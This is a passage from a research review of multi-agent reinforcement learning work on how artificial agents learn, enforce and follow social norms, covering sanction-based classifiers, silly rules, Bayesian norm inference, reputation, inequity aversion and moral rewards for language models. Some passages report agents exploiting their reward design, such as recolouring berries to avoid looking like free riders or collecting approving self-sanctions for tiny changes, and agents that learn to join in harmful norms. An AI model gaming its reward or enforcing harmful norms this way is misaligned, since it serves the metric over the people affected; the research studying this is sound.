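The other game is a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution. Apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on removing one kind. In both games, agents take on a colour that shows which work they last did and turn grey if they eat without working, so free riders are easy to spot.

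Over 20 training runs of Allelopathic Harvest and 10 of Clean Up, groups with the social term earned more on average than groups using the same learning algorithm without it, even after subtracting what they lost to punishment. These earnings excluded the social term, so agents could not raise them simply by zapping. In Allelopathic Harvest, the most common colour rose to more than half of the berries on average, though runs differed widely.

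Agents with the social term zapped about as often as the comparison groups in Allelopathic Harvest and more often in Clean Up, so they did not do better by fighting less. Agents without the term zapped mostly to drive rivals away from food, whereas those with it aimed more of their zaps at free riders and at agents planting the wrong colour, which taught those agents to change.

Vinitsky and colleagues also tested changes to the design in Clean Up. Agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves still beat the comparison agents, but by less. The same was true when α and β were both 0.9 instead of 1 and 2. The method was more sensitive to when the classifier stopped learning. In the main experiments, its training ended after 50 million to 100 million steps. When training continued, the group's score rose early and then fell, possibly because once everyone stops breaking a rule,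 the record no longer contains examples of anyone being punished for it, and the classifier forgets the rule.

The colours help the agents a lot, because the classifier is given a single image and can learn only norms whose violation leaves a visible trace. They also caused a problem in Allelopathic Harvest, where agents learned to recolour berries rapidly so that others would not mistake them for free riders. Vinitsky and colleagues fixed this by making agents less likely to turn grey as one colour took over the field.

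### How enforcement starts

In these games, rewarding agents for punishing what the group punishes can establish a shared pattern of punishment even when the group starts without one. Untrained agents act at random, so they sometimes zap each other, and they soon learn to zap for food. Each agent's classifier learns whatever pattern these zaps happen to have. Agents then earn a reward for following the pattern, which makes it stronger and easier for every other classifier to learn. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

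The classifier's training strengthens this effect by giving zaps and non-zaps equal total weight, although agents usually don't zap. As a result, a well-trained Ψ exceeds 0.5 wherever zaps are more common than average, even if they are still rare. A weak tendency to zap certain targets is therefore enough to start a norm. Suppose agents take 2% of their opportunities to zap overall, and 4% when the target is grey. Ψ for a grey target is then about 0.67, so zapping grey agents earns a reward even though agents pass up 96% of their chances to do it.

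The designers still have to supply the beam, and the agents must interpret a zap as disapproval. They also need a motive to punish along with the group. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* suggests a simpler origin for the first sanctions among people. Humans and other animals tend to like familiar things and dislike surprises. Someone who sees unfamiliar behaviour may feel bad and be less friendly to the person responsible, without any special urge to enforce norms. Since the behaviour that adults approve of is also more common, people would often react this way to those who break norms. A penalty on prediction errors could give an agent the same start, though the agent would then also punish behaviour that is unusual but harmless.

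People also learn how to punish. Metanorms, the rules about enforcing norms, vary substantially between societies. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, a 2026 study, examines whether people who watch others punish certain violations pick up general rules and apply them to new violations. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents learn whom to zap, but they can't learn how to punish because they have only one way of doing it.

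### Why the norm may be a bad one

The reward for punishing in line with the group doesn't depend on whether a norm helps anyone. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue berries early on and punish free riders, the group can settle on blue even though every agent prefers red or green. Several groups ended up with mostly blue fields.

If the agents ate everything that grew, an all-blue field would be worth a third less to them than an all-red or all-green one, but more than twice as much as an equal mixture. Much of the benefit comes from agreeing on some colour, so a poor norm can still be better than none. However, other agents would zap an agent that planted red in a blue field, and the frozen classifiers would keep rewarding them for it.

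A norm may not even be this useful. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games their agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms. They see this as an advantage for social science, because real societies have such norms too, but it would be a serious fault in a machine that joins a human community. Where people publicly punish something that most of them privately accept, as they might in Bicchieri's example of the veil, this agent would learn to join in, and others would then see its punishments as evidence that the norm has support.

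### The argument for silly rules

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls norms that have no practical effect "silly rules". Breaking a dress code, for example, may offend people but has no direct material effect on them, whereas breaking an important rule, such as a speed limit, directly harms someone else.

The main example is arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used 9. The one man who makes longer arrows with bright feathers is mocked and doesn't socialize with the rest of the village. A robot that learned only the useful steps would make working arrows but break Awá norms.

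Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules help people judge whether their group still enforces its rules. In their model, each interaction involves a potential rule-breaker, a victim and a bystander. The potential rule-breaker complies if the bystander is someone who punishes violations. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 point if the potential rule-breaker complies and loses 1 otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim's payoff is 0 either way. Members don't know what share of the group are punishers, but they learn from each bystander they meet. They can also leave the group for a payoff of 0, so staying is worthwhile if more than half of the members are punishers.

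Suppose a member's past experience is worth only two observations, 1.2 of punishers and 0.8 of non-punishers, so the member estimates that 60% of bystanders punish. If the next bystander doesn't punish, the estimate drops to 1.2/3, or 40%, and the member may leave a good group. Silly rules provide more bystanders to observe without putting anything important at risk. If they govern 90% of interactions, and these interactions add to the important ones rather than replace them, a member gets ten observations for every important interaction.

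In simulations of 1,000 groups of 100 members, having many silly rules helped groups whose members had become unsure how many of the others were punishers. When 60% were punishers and silly rules placed little burden on members, about 75% of the groups in which 90% of the rules were silly survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members remaining. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before stabilizing. When only 40% were punishers, so that leaving was the right choice, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

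When members were already confident about each other, silly rules lowered their payoffs without any benefit. Punishers give up a small amount of payoff in every interaction to show that they will punish. If they give up 0.02 per interaction and 90% of the rules are silly, they lose 0.2 for every important interaction. That equals the victim's average gain in a group with 60% punishers, and each member is the victim only half the time. Groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly when punishers gave up this much.

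### An experiment with a pointless taboo

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found another way that learning agents can benefit from a pointless rule in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). Their agents gather berries of 24 colours, and each berry is worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats it, further berries yield only 1 point each. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it is hard to learn which colour is poisonous.

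When one agent zaps another, the attacker loses 20 points and the target loses 35. Köster and colleagues compared three sets of rules. The first had no taboos, the second made the poisonous berry taboo, and the third also made a harmless berry taboo. When an agent eats a taboo berry, the other agents see it change colour, but it can't see the change itself. Any agent that then zaps it receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

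Each population had 12 agents, with eight playing at a time. Five populations trained without taboos, 15 with only the useful taboo and 15 with both taboos. Without taboos, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With a taboo, being zapped soon after eating it gave them an immediate reason to stop. They eventually earned more in total, even though each successful punishment lowered the group's score by 20 points.

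Adding the pointless taboo helped further in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared the total reward of groups with one taboo and groups with two:

| Period | Test result | Two-taboo advantage, in standard deviations | Significant after correcting for ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | t = 3.94, p = 0.0005 | About 1.4 | Yes |
| Fifth | t = 3.26, p = 0.003 | About 1.2 | Yes |
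| Sixth | t = 2.43, p = 0.022 | About 0.9 | No |

These are large differences, but they are temporary. The pointless taboo speeds up learning without raising the final score.

Köster and colleagues explain the result by saying that agents learn to punish before they learn to obey the taboos. Chasing and zapping an offender is the same skill whatever the offence, so a second taboo gives agents more practice at it. Agents must learn to avoid each taboo berry separately, and they have no reason to learn this until others punish reliably. Among the groups with only the useful taboo, those that punished more often early in training spent much less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). The correlation was weaker among the groups with two taboos (−0.39) and could have been due to chance, perhaps because all of these groups punished a lot early on.

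To check what individuals had learned, Köster and colleagues put single agents, with learning turned off, in a room containing only one berry or one offender. Agents trained with both taboos were quicker to zap the offender and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. This makes it unlikely that the result came only from how the groups happened to interact.

An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), suggests when a pointless rule helps. The benefit tended to be larger with more players, more kinds of berry or slower poison, though it didn't rise steadily with any of them. It was greatest with eight players, the number in the main experiment. Some groups with only the useful taboo went back to zapping innocent agents, while groups that also had the pointless one did not.

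Here the game defines what is taboo and rewards agents for enforcing it. The experiment therefore shows how agents learn to enforce rules, but not where the rules or the reward for enforcing them come from. Köster and colleagues point to the agent of Vinitsky and colleagues as one possible source of that reward. They also suggest that people may first have punished on behalf of victims who rewarded them for helping.

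Both arguments for silly rules concern the system of enforcement as a whole, so they don't justify any particular silly rule. An agent still has to tell silly rules from important ones, because when it can't obey every rule, it should break the silly ones first. A classifier trained on sanctions can't make this distinction, because it gives a high Ψ to any behaviour the group punishes, whatever the reason.

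### Inferring norms from what people avoid

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built agents that learn norms without sanctions. Each agent assumes that the others share a set of norms and mostly follow them while pursuing their own interests. When another agent passes up an easy gain, the observer treats a norm as a likely explanation.

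The agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent gives a 5% chance to a norm against taking apples from someone else's land, and expects people to leave such an apple alone 90% of the time if the norm exists and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Each time the agent sees someone leave an apple alone, its odds that the norm exists are multiplied by 4.5. Its belief rises to 19% after one observation, 52% after two, 83% after three and 96% after four. If it then sees someone take an apple, its belief falls to 73%.

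What the agent believes then affects its reward:

total reward = extrinsic reward − sum over broken norms of (belief in the norm × cost of breaking it)

So this method does have a special reward for following norms, rather than for enforcing them. It also removes the need for sanctions as a source of information. Oldenburg and Tan argue that motivation is less of a problem for machines than for people because designers can often build it in. They also point out that sanctions are both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to comply with it.

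In the main test, a new agent watched three experienced agents follow five norms about apples, land, cleaning and payment. It considered 68 possible norms. After 300 steps, it assigned a probability of at least 95% to 83% of the real ones. Learning from sanctions takes millions of steps, but the comparison is uneven because agents such as those of Köster and colleagues start with raw pixels and have to learn how to move, eat and aim. Oldenburg and Tan's agents start with a model of the game, a planning method and a list of candidate norms.

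The new agent also believed in many norms that did not exist. Only 32% of the norms it accepted were real, which suggests about four real norms and nine false ones. Some of the false norms overlapped with real ones, and others came from coincidences. For example, the river was rarely very dirty because the others kept cleaning it, so the agent concluded that moving around while the river was very dirty was forbidden. It also missed the real norm that farmers had to pay cleaners in apples. Farmers often couldn't catch the cleaners, and the agent's belief in this obligation reached only 40% on average. Sanctions would help with both kinds of mistake, because nobody punishes an agent for moving while the river is dirty, and a cleaner's anger is good evidence that a payment was due.

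Oldenburg and Tan also replaced old agents with new ones that knew no norms. A prohibition survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations tended to die out even when agents lived for 600 steps, because they came up less often and agents sometimes abandoned them halfway.

This approach gives a different explanation of how norms start. Three agents with no established norms tried out possible ones, saw each other seem to follow them, and came to agree on a set without any punishment. Many of these norms were useless. The agents cared about obeying norms for its own sake, so a norm could last without benefiting anyone.

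Compared with learning from sanctions, Bayesian inference better explains how a newcomer can learn a rule from a few observations, and why someone might obey it where nobody punishes violations. It is worse at explaining why a selfish agent would obey norms, because an agent with a violation cost of zero could learn every norm perfectly and still ignore them all.

### Following norms without a social reward

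*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) uses no social reward. It models a person as having something like a large language model in the brain. To decide what to do, the person in effect asks what someone like them would do in a situation like this, and the network completes the pattern from memory and past learning.

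In one example, Alice is hungry, likes apples and sees an apple and a banana. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana, and the model can predict this without assigning a number to Bob's disapproval.

Sanctions still have a place in the theory, because Leibo and colleagues call behaviour normative if a widely shared convention of approval and disapproval encourages it. They define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent. People can state explicit norms, such as laws, and can follow them by keeping them in mind. Implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone, are hard to put into words, and people absorb them through repeated experience. In an artificial network, an explicit norm would correspond to a rule in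 the prompt, and an implicit norm to a habit in the weights.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues against models based on reward. Someone has to choose the payoffs in these models, and small changes in the order of the payoffs can completely change the outcome. This is a fair criticism of the agents described so far. Vinitsky and colleagues, for example, tried several values of α and β before settling on the ones they used. Leibo and colleagues don't deny that incentives affect people, but argue that pattern completion explains the same behaviour more simply and also explains where people's preferences come from.

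The claim that the theory is simple is doubtful, because the theory replaces a few hand-chosen numbers with a network that was trained on an enormous amount of human culture and already contains most of the norms in question. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that their approach explains less about how culture first arose. If pattern completion and reward can explain the same behaviour, observing more of that behaviour won't settle which theory is right.

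It is strongest at explaining how people handle the many norms that depend on context. Nobody could write a reward term for every detail of how to behave at a funeral, in an office or with a friend's family. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. Specifying this in a reward function once looked difficult, but a language model can already predict that someone probably wants the phone. For norms that are common in human writing, an agent may need no special reward to recognize what is appropriate.

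A norm absent from the training data is a harder test. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a language-model newcomer among agents that discussed exam questions but answered only those who followed an arbitrary rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". If the newcomer broke the rule, it got no useful reply and lost the benefit of the others' reasoning. It could observe the group and remember the last ten discussions, but nobody told it the rule. Memory alone was not enough, even with a frontier model.

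The newcomer did much better with an extra module that rewrote its answers to fit the group's norm, though success varied greatly between norms and models. One version of the module asked a language model to work out the norm and then apply it. Leibo and colleagues describe human decisions in a similar way, as a series of questions that people in effect ask themselves. The result suggests that language models need prompting to look for norms, but it is not evidence that they need a social reward.

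The modules were much worse at telling norms from habits. When the other agents also had irrelevant habits, such as using a particular symbol, the newcomer copied them along with the rule, and the versions that followed the rule best also copied the most habits. Paying attention to which answers the group had refused reduced the copying, but explicitly penalizing unnecessary imitation did not stop it.

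## Rewards for reputation, fairness and keeping a moral rule

An agent that has to learn a group's norms can mistake the group's habits for rules. A designer can avoid this by choosing a standard in advance and rewarding the agent according to how it compares with that standard. The agent then only has to measure something definite, such as its share of the work, its earnings or its last move, not predict how anyone will react. Several of these rewards have produced cooperation, and their failures suggest what predicting reactions would add.

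### Reputation as a share of the work

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* and the 2025 version by Hughes and colleagues share one model and one experiment. Their agents play Clean Up, where everyone wants to pick apples but someone has to clean the river. Each agent has a cleaning record c, and the social term compares it with the group's average record c̄:

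social term = −α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0)

The first part penalizes an agent for cleaning less than average, and the second penalizes it for cleaning more. Each agent has its own α between 2.4 and 3.0 and its own β between 0.16 and 0.20, so the penalty for falling behind is about 15 times the penalty for getting ahead by the same amount. Records fade by 3% per step, so a step of cleaning counts half as much after about 23 steps.

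The social term is never positive, so agents still have to pick apples to get any positive reward. It is also zero whenever everyone has the same record, even if nobody has cleaned. Random exploration early in training can get cleaning started. When one agent happens to clean, the average rises, and the others receive the large penalty until they clean too, while the first agent receives only the small one. Hughes and colleagues therefore describe the reward as a nudge that helps the group discover cleaning, rather than as a preference for altruism.

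The 2021 version justifies the reward by arguing that a poor reputation makes someone a less attractive partner. The 2025 version adds competitive altruism, the theory that people compete to look generous because sacrificing something for others is a believable sign of quality. But agents in the game can't choose their partners, so the built-in reward replaces the benefit that a good reputation would otherwise bring.

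The experiment compared an identifiable condition with an anonymous one. In the identifiable condition, each player had a different colour and everyone could see how much each player had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike. People saw only their own cleaning record, and the agents received very noisy records. The researchers trained 120 agents for each condition and tested them in groups of five. They also recruited 120 people, who played seven two-minute rounds in each condition and earned money for their points.

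| Group average per round | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | People, identifiable | People, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points earned | 604 | 339 | 1,227 | 982 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 | 396 | 337 |
| Territoriality, from 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

People's rounds were twice as long as the agents' and had different settings for apples and pollution, so only the gaps between conditions are comparable. Being identifiable raised earnings by 78% for the agents but only 25% for people. Anonymous groups of people still did 85% as much cleaning as identifiable ones, so Hughes and colleagues overstate the effect when they conclude that anonymity destroys human cooperation in this game.

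The model did better at predicting how people would cooperate. Both people and agents could have divided the river into territories, but when they were identifiable they relied more on taking turns. The agents scored 0.75 when identifiable and 0.56 when anonymous, on a scale from 0 (one player takes every turn in the river) to 1 (all five rotate). The reward alone doesn't explain this choice, because five players who each cleaned their own stretch would also have equal records. Hughes and colleagues suggest that turns are easier to learn. A player who sees a cleaner leave the river will soon see fewer apples, which is a reliable cue to go and clean. Players who move around at random are unlikely to stay in separate territories long enough to discover that this works.

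Reputation is a less certain explanation for the human results. On a seven-point scale, people rated their concern about what others thought of their cleaning at an average of 4.03 when they were identifiable and 1.82 when they were anonymous. But the anonymous condition also hid who had cleaned recently, which players need to know to take turns cleaning even if they don't care about their reputations. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that another mechanism could produce the same pattern.

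The agents calculate their social term from the records they observe, so anonymity reduces their cleaning by adding noise to that term rather than by making them expect fewer people to judge them. An agent that could see everyone's record while its own was hidden from others would still receive the full penalty for shirking, whereas someone who cared only about their reputation would have no reason to clean. The reward is therefore closer to a private standard of doing one's share than to a concern for what others think.

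The designers also tell the agents which behaviour counts, since the records measure only cleaning. Hughes and colleagues suggest that agents might instead learn this from public sanctions, as Vinitsky and colleagues' agents do, and that selection between groups could weed out useless or harmful norms.

### How an agent's policy would do against itself

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that have to learn what a reputation means. Ten agents meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and its partner gains 5. Each agent's reputation is a public label, 0 or 1. After each encounter, a central judge applies a norm called stern judging, which gives an agent a 1 if it cooperated with a partner labelled 1 or defected against a partner labelled 0, and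 a 0 otherwise.

Evolutionary models, in which agents copy whoever is doing well, predict that about 70% of choices will be cooperative under this norm. Agents that learned from their own experience cooperated much less. When the benefit of cooperation was five times the cost, they cooperated about as rarely as under a norm that labelled everyone 0, and even at ten times the cost, cooperation reached only about 40%. A good norm makes cooperation stable once most agents practise it, but universal defection is also stable, and the agents usually learned to defect first.

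The researchers then added an introspective reward, which depends on how the agent's policy would do against a copy of itself:

total reward = (1 − w) × payoff against the partner + w × payoff against a copy

The paper's printed formula puts the weight on the opposite term, but in its discussion and results, a higher weight means more introspection. Two copies that cooperate earn 4 points each, and two that defect earn nothing. If labels are ignored, cooperating is therefore better when 4w > 1 − w, which means w > 0.2. The same threshold applies to a population in which agents meet their own kind with probability w and a random partner otherwise. Evolutionary theorists have long used this kind of sorting to explain cooperation.

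Introspection raised cooperation to at most 75%. It worked best at a weight of about 0.8, and beyond that the agents paid too little attention to their real partners. The remaining problem was that the agents didn't agree on what the labels meant. Some learned to cooperate with partners labelled 1, and others with partners labelled 0. Either policy does well against a copy of itself, so introspection can't help an agent choose between them. Under stern judging, agents with the first policy end up labelled 1 and those with the second end up labelled 0, so agents cooperate within their own group and defect against the other.

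A few agents with fixed behaviour solved this. When 20% of the population always cooperated with partners labelled 1 and defected against the rest, the learners came to do the same. With an introspection weight of 0.6, fixing 5% of the population was enough to bring cooperation to at least 90%. Cooperation was much harder to reach when the agents also had to assign the labels. Fixing half of the population then produced only 30% cooperation among the learners, and adding introspection raised this to 80%. In 75% of cases, these agents settled on a simpler norm, labelling cooperators good and defectors bad whoever their partners were.

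An introspective agent needs the game's payoffs but no information about other agents, so its reward is among the social rewards that take the least computation. The reward can help the agent learn that mutual cooperation is worthwhile, but it can't identify the convention the others are using, because that depends on them.

### Inequity aversion

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model of fairness that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999. With N players, agent i receives:

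total reward = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the agent's extrinsic reward, the sums run over the other players, and each e is a total of a player's recent rewards, with older rewards counting less. The original model used the payoffs of a single decision. In a video game, two players may eat the same number of apples at different times, so comparing their rewards at each step would make them look unequal. The agents therefore compare recent totals.

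The α term penalizes an agent for having less than others, and the β term penalizes it for having more. The researchers call these envy and guilt, but this guilt doesn't depend on what others expected. Their strongest results came with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05. With these weights, an agent with a recent total of 6, alongside four others with 10, 2, 2 and 2, would lose 5 points for having less than the first player and 0.15 for having more than the other three.

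Groups of five agents played Clean Up and Harvest, an earlier version of Commons Harvest. In both games, an agent could pay 1 point to fine another agent 50. Envy and guilt had quite different effects:

| Game | Guilt | Envy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | Large improvement, with two agents steadily cleaning | No improvement |
| Harvest | Small improvement | Large improvement, even with only one envious agent |

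In Clean Up, a guilty agent can reduce its penalty by cleaning, which creates apples for the others to eat. An envious agent can fine the apple eaters, but this doesn't make cleaning more attractive. Harvest requires agents to hold back, and an envious agent fines others at the moment they overeat. Guilt works poorly in Harvest because it varies with how the remaining apples happen to be arranged.

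When the researchers delayed the social term, its benefit disappeared. The damage from selfish behaviour builds up slowly in both games, so a learner has trouble connecting it with its cause. A gap in rewards appears immediately and can act as an early warning.

In another test, pairs of agents were in separate rooms with buttons that affected each other's apples. Guilty agents pressed a button that gave away some of their own apples, though this could only lower their score. Envious agents pressed one that removed apples from a richer player, though they gained no apples by it. Envy can be satisfied by making others poorer. This also happened on a larger scale in Harvest, where the envious agents kept more apples growing but lost a huge amount to fines. Each fine destroys 51 points, equal to 51 apples.

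Guilt avoids this waste but is easy to exploit. Hughes and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that it works only if most of the group has it, because an agent without guilt can eat while guilty agents clean. Anonymity should make no difference to either kind of agent, since, as Hughes and colleagues point out in the reputation study, these agents respond to how rewards are distributed, not to who has which reward.

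### Letting evolution choose the social preference

The right mixture of envy and guilt seems to depend on the game, so choosing it by hand is risky. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* uses simulated evolution to choose it. Each player's social term comes from a small neural network with two hidden units, whose inputs are the recent rewards of all five players. Agents learn to play by ordinary reinforcement learning. On a slower timescale, the system copies the more successful reward networks and makes small random changes to their weights.

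As in standard evolutionary theory, the result depended on who benefited from a good network:

| Reward network | How players were grouped | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | At random | About 0 points in Clean Up and 400 in Harvest |
| None | With others who had recently cooperated about as much | No better |
| One for each agent | At random | No better in Clean Up, somewhat better in Harvest |
| One for each agent | With others who had recently cooperated about as much | Very good in both games |
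| One shared by all five players and selected for their total score | At random | About as good, and similar to hand-designed inequity aversion |

In the fourth row, generous agents mostly meet other generous agents, so their generosity benefits them. Grouping agents this way requires a reliable measure of cooperativeness, which the simulator supplied. The shared network in the last row works without such a measure because all five players have the same motives in any episode. The paper compares the shared network to a cultural norm, which can spread because groups that adopt it do well, even if it doesn't benefit each individual who follows it.

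Evolution produced different preferences in the two games. In Clean Up, a simple network was enough, and it rewarded agents when others did well. In Harvest, the network had two large weights with opposite signs, perhaps because an agent there also has to object when others take too much.

One version of the network took the other players' value estimates as input instead of their past rewards, so an agent responded to what the others expected to earn soon. This worked better than having no social term, but it was less stable than using past rewards and generally did worse. Value estimates are poor early in training, which made the social term poor too. These agents could read the estimates directly from the other players' networks, and an agent that had to infer them would probably do worse still.

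### Moral rules as rewards

A designer can also take the standard from moral philosophy. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave simple learners one of several moral rewards:

- A utilitarian agent receives the sum of both players' payoffs.
- A deontological agent, which follows a duty whatever the consequences, loses 5 points if it defects against someone who cooperated in the previous round.
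- An equality agent receives 1 minus the gap between the two payoffs divided by their sum.
- A kindness agent receives 5 points whenever it cooperates.

The moral reward replaces the points from the game. Only the utilitarian agent's reward still directly includes its own payoff, as part of the sum of both players' payoffs. The agents remember only the last round, and each pair plays 10,000 rounds.

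In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 1. The table shows each agent's reward in this game and how the agent did against a selfish learner.

| Agent | Both cooperate | It cooperates alone | It defects alone | Both defect | Result against a selfish partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | Both defect |
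| Utilitarian | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | Exploited in every run |
| Deontological | 0 | 0 | 0 or −5 | 0 or −5 | Exploited in every run |
| Equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | Both defect |
| Kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | Exploited in every run |

The exploitation follows from the rewards. The utilitarian and kindness agents get more reward for cooperating, whatever the partner does. The deontological agent could retaliate against a defector without breaking its rule, but it gets no reward for doing so. The equality agent protects itself because it gets more reward for mutual defection than for cooperating with a defector. However, it gets the same reward for mutual defection as for mutual cooperation, and two equality agents ended up defecting against each other in half of the runs.

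The same agents did better in games with less temptation. In a Volunteer's Dilemma, or Chicken, a selfish partner exploited the cooperative moral agents in about 56% of runs. In a Stag Hunt, it exploited them in at most 43% of runs, and the two players cooperated in more than half. When these moral agents met one another, they cooperated in all three games. The equality agent sometimes exploited them, but it stopped doing so in the prisoner's dilemma after longer training.

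They also tried an even mixture of equality and kindness, to represent a person with several virtues. The resulting agent behaved almost exactly like one rewarded only for kindness. Against a defector, with the kindness bonus scaled to 1, the mixture gives a reward of 0.7 for cooperating and 0.5 for defecting, so the bonus outweighs the unfairness of being cheated. Only a very high weight on equality made the agent defensive, and it then cooperated less.

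### Teaching a language model a moral rule

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used similar rewards to train a language model, the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They present this as a more transparent alternative to learning values from human ratings, because anyone can read the reward and see which value it represents.

The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against either tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move, or another copy of itself that was also being trained. The prompt gave the payoffs and the last round's moves, but called the moves "action1" and "action2" to keep the model from recalling what it had read about the game. The prompt also asked which action would score the most points, so a model with a moral reward had to learn to act against that goal whenever it conflicted with the reward.

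Each model trained for 1,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs. The model learned to defect when its reward was the game's own points, and to cooperate with a tit-for-tat opponent when its reward was utilitarian. A deontological penalty of 3 points almost entirely stopped it from defecting against cooperators. A model trained on both this penalty and the game's points cooperated about half the time but still avoided defecting against cooperators. Switching to a moral reward halfway through training partly reversed a selfish strategy, and in later tests these models behaved much like those trained only on the moral reward.

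To test whether the model had learned a value or just a move, the researchers gave it new action names and four new games: Stag Hunt, Chicken, Bach or Stravinsky (where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes) and Defective Coordination (where the best joint result requires defection). Each model played 50 test games against a random opponent. The researchers measured moral regret, the difference between the maximum moral reward the model could have received and the reward it did receive.

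| Training reward | Behaviour in the new games | Moral regret by its own standard |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Almost never defected against a cooperator, and usually defected against a defector | Very small in all four |
| Utilitarian | Cooperated almost every time | Lower than in the training game in Chicken, higher in the other three, and especially high in Defective Coordination |

The utilitarian model had learned to cooperate rather than to maximize the total. Cooperating maximizes the total in the training game but not in every other game. The model also followed the deontological rule about as well as the model trained on that rule, since an agent that always cooperates never betrays a cooperator. Low regret on the rule is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the rule.

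The deontological result is more persuasive because the model responded to its opponent's last move. It also differs from the 2023 result, in which agents with nearly the same reward cooperated with defectors. Both responses to a defector earn zero reward, so the choice depends on other influences, such as the training opponent or the model's earlier training.

*MoralReason* (2025) argues that the test games are too similar to the training game to prove that the model generalizes, and that rewarding only the final action doesn't reveal the model's reasons. Some details support the first objection. The new names were "action3" for cooperating and "action4" for defecting, so the cooperative action still had the lower number. Some of what the model learned was also tied to the original names. It couldn't adjust when the researchers swapped their meanings, and it tended to repeat its learned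 pattern in response to unrelated prompts that used those names and mentioned a game but contained no payoffs.

Models can also be trained to imitate examples of moral choices instead of being rewarded for making them. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* trained one model on choices calculated from a selfish payoff formula (the "rational" model) and another on choices from a moral one. In trust games, the moral model invested at a rate of 0.99 and repaid trust at a rate of 0.88. The two models behaved similarly in ultimatum games, where one player proposes a split and the other can reject it. Both always proposed an equal split, and the rational model accepted offers slightly more often (0.56 against 0.49). A model may propose an equal split because it is fair or just because a lower offer might be rejected, so behaviour in one game can't show which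 motive the model has learned.

### Agents that sanction themselves

Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, call their social term a self-directed sanction. It is a sanction only by analogy, because no other agent approves or disapproves. After each action, an agent checks whether everyone's well-being has improved, worsened or stayed the same by three standards: the total, the well-being of the worst-off agent and the distance from perfect equality. Each result determines a sanction, and the agent adds the average of the three sanctions to its extrinsic reward.

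The agents gather berries in a world where each can collect only one colour and some colours are more plentiful. They can eat berries or throw them to others. The table compares societies of agents that used no principle, one principle or all three.

| Society | Total berries | Berries of the best-off | Berries of the worst-off | Inequality (0 is equal) | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
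| Egoist | 69.1 | 35.5 | 2.06 | 0.43 | 95.1 |
| Utilitarian | 77.1 | 42.9 | 1.96 | 0.48 | 100.6 |
| Helping the worst-off | 79.5 | 38.0 | 2.09 | 0.42 | 106.2 |
| Egalitarian | 65.8 | 29.3 | 3.23 | 0.38 | 94.8 |
| All three combined | 78.6 | 35.0 | 2.81 | 0.37 | 106.9 |

The combined agents came first or second on every measure except how many berries the best-off got. Some of the leads are tiny, such as 0.37 against 0.38 for inequality, and the results are preliminary averages with no measure of variation.

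Agents that followed a single principle were surprisingly bad at achieving its goal. Those rewarded for helping the worst-off left them barely better off than egoists did, but produced the highest total. Egalitarian agents did the most for the worst-off. One possible reason is that the sanction depends only on the direction of a change, so a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one. An agent can therefore collect many approving sanctions while doing little to advance the principle's goal.

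### What predicting reactions would add

The rewards differ a lot in what an agent has to observe and in how well it copes with selfish partners.

| Reward | What the agent must observe | With selfish partners | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Everyone's recent contributions | Does less as the average falls | No penalty if everyone shirks equally |
| Introspection | The payoffs of the game | Depends on how it has learned to use labels | Can't choose between conventions |
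| Guilt about having more | Everyone's rewards | Easy to exploit | Needs most of the group to share it |
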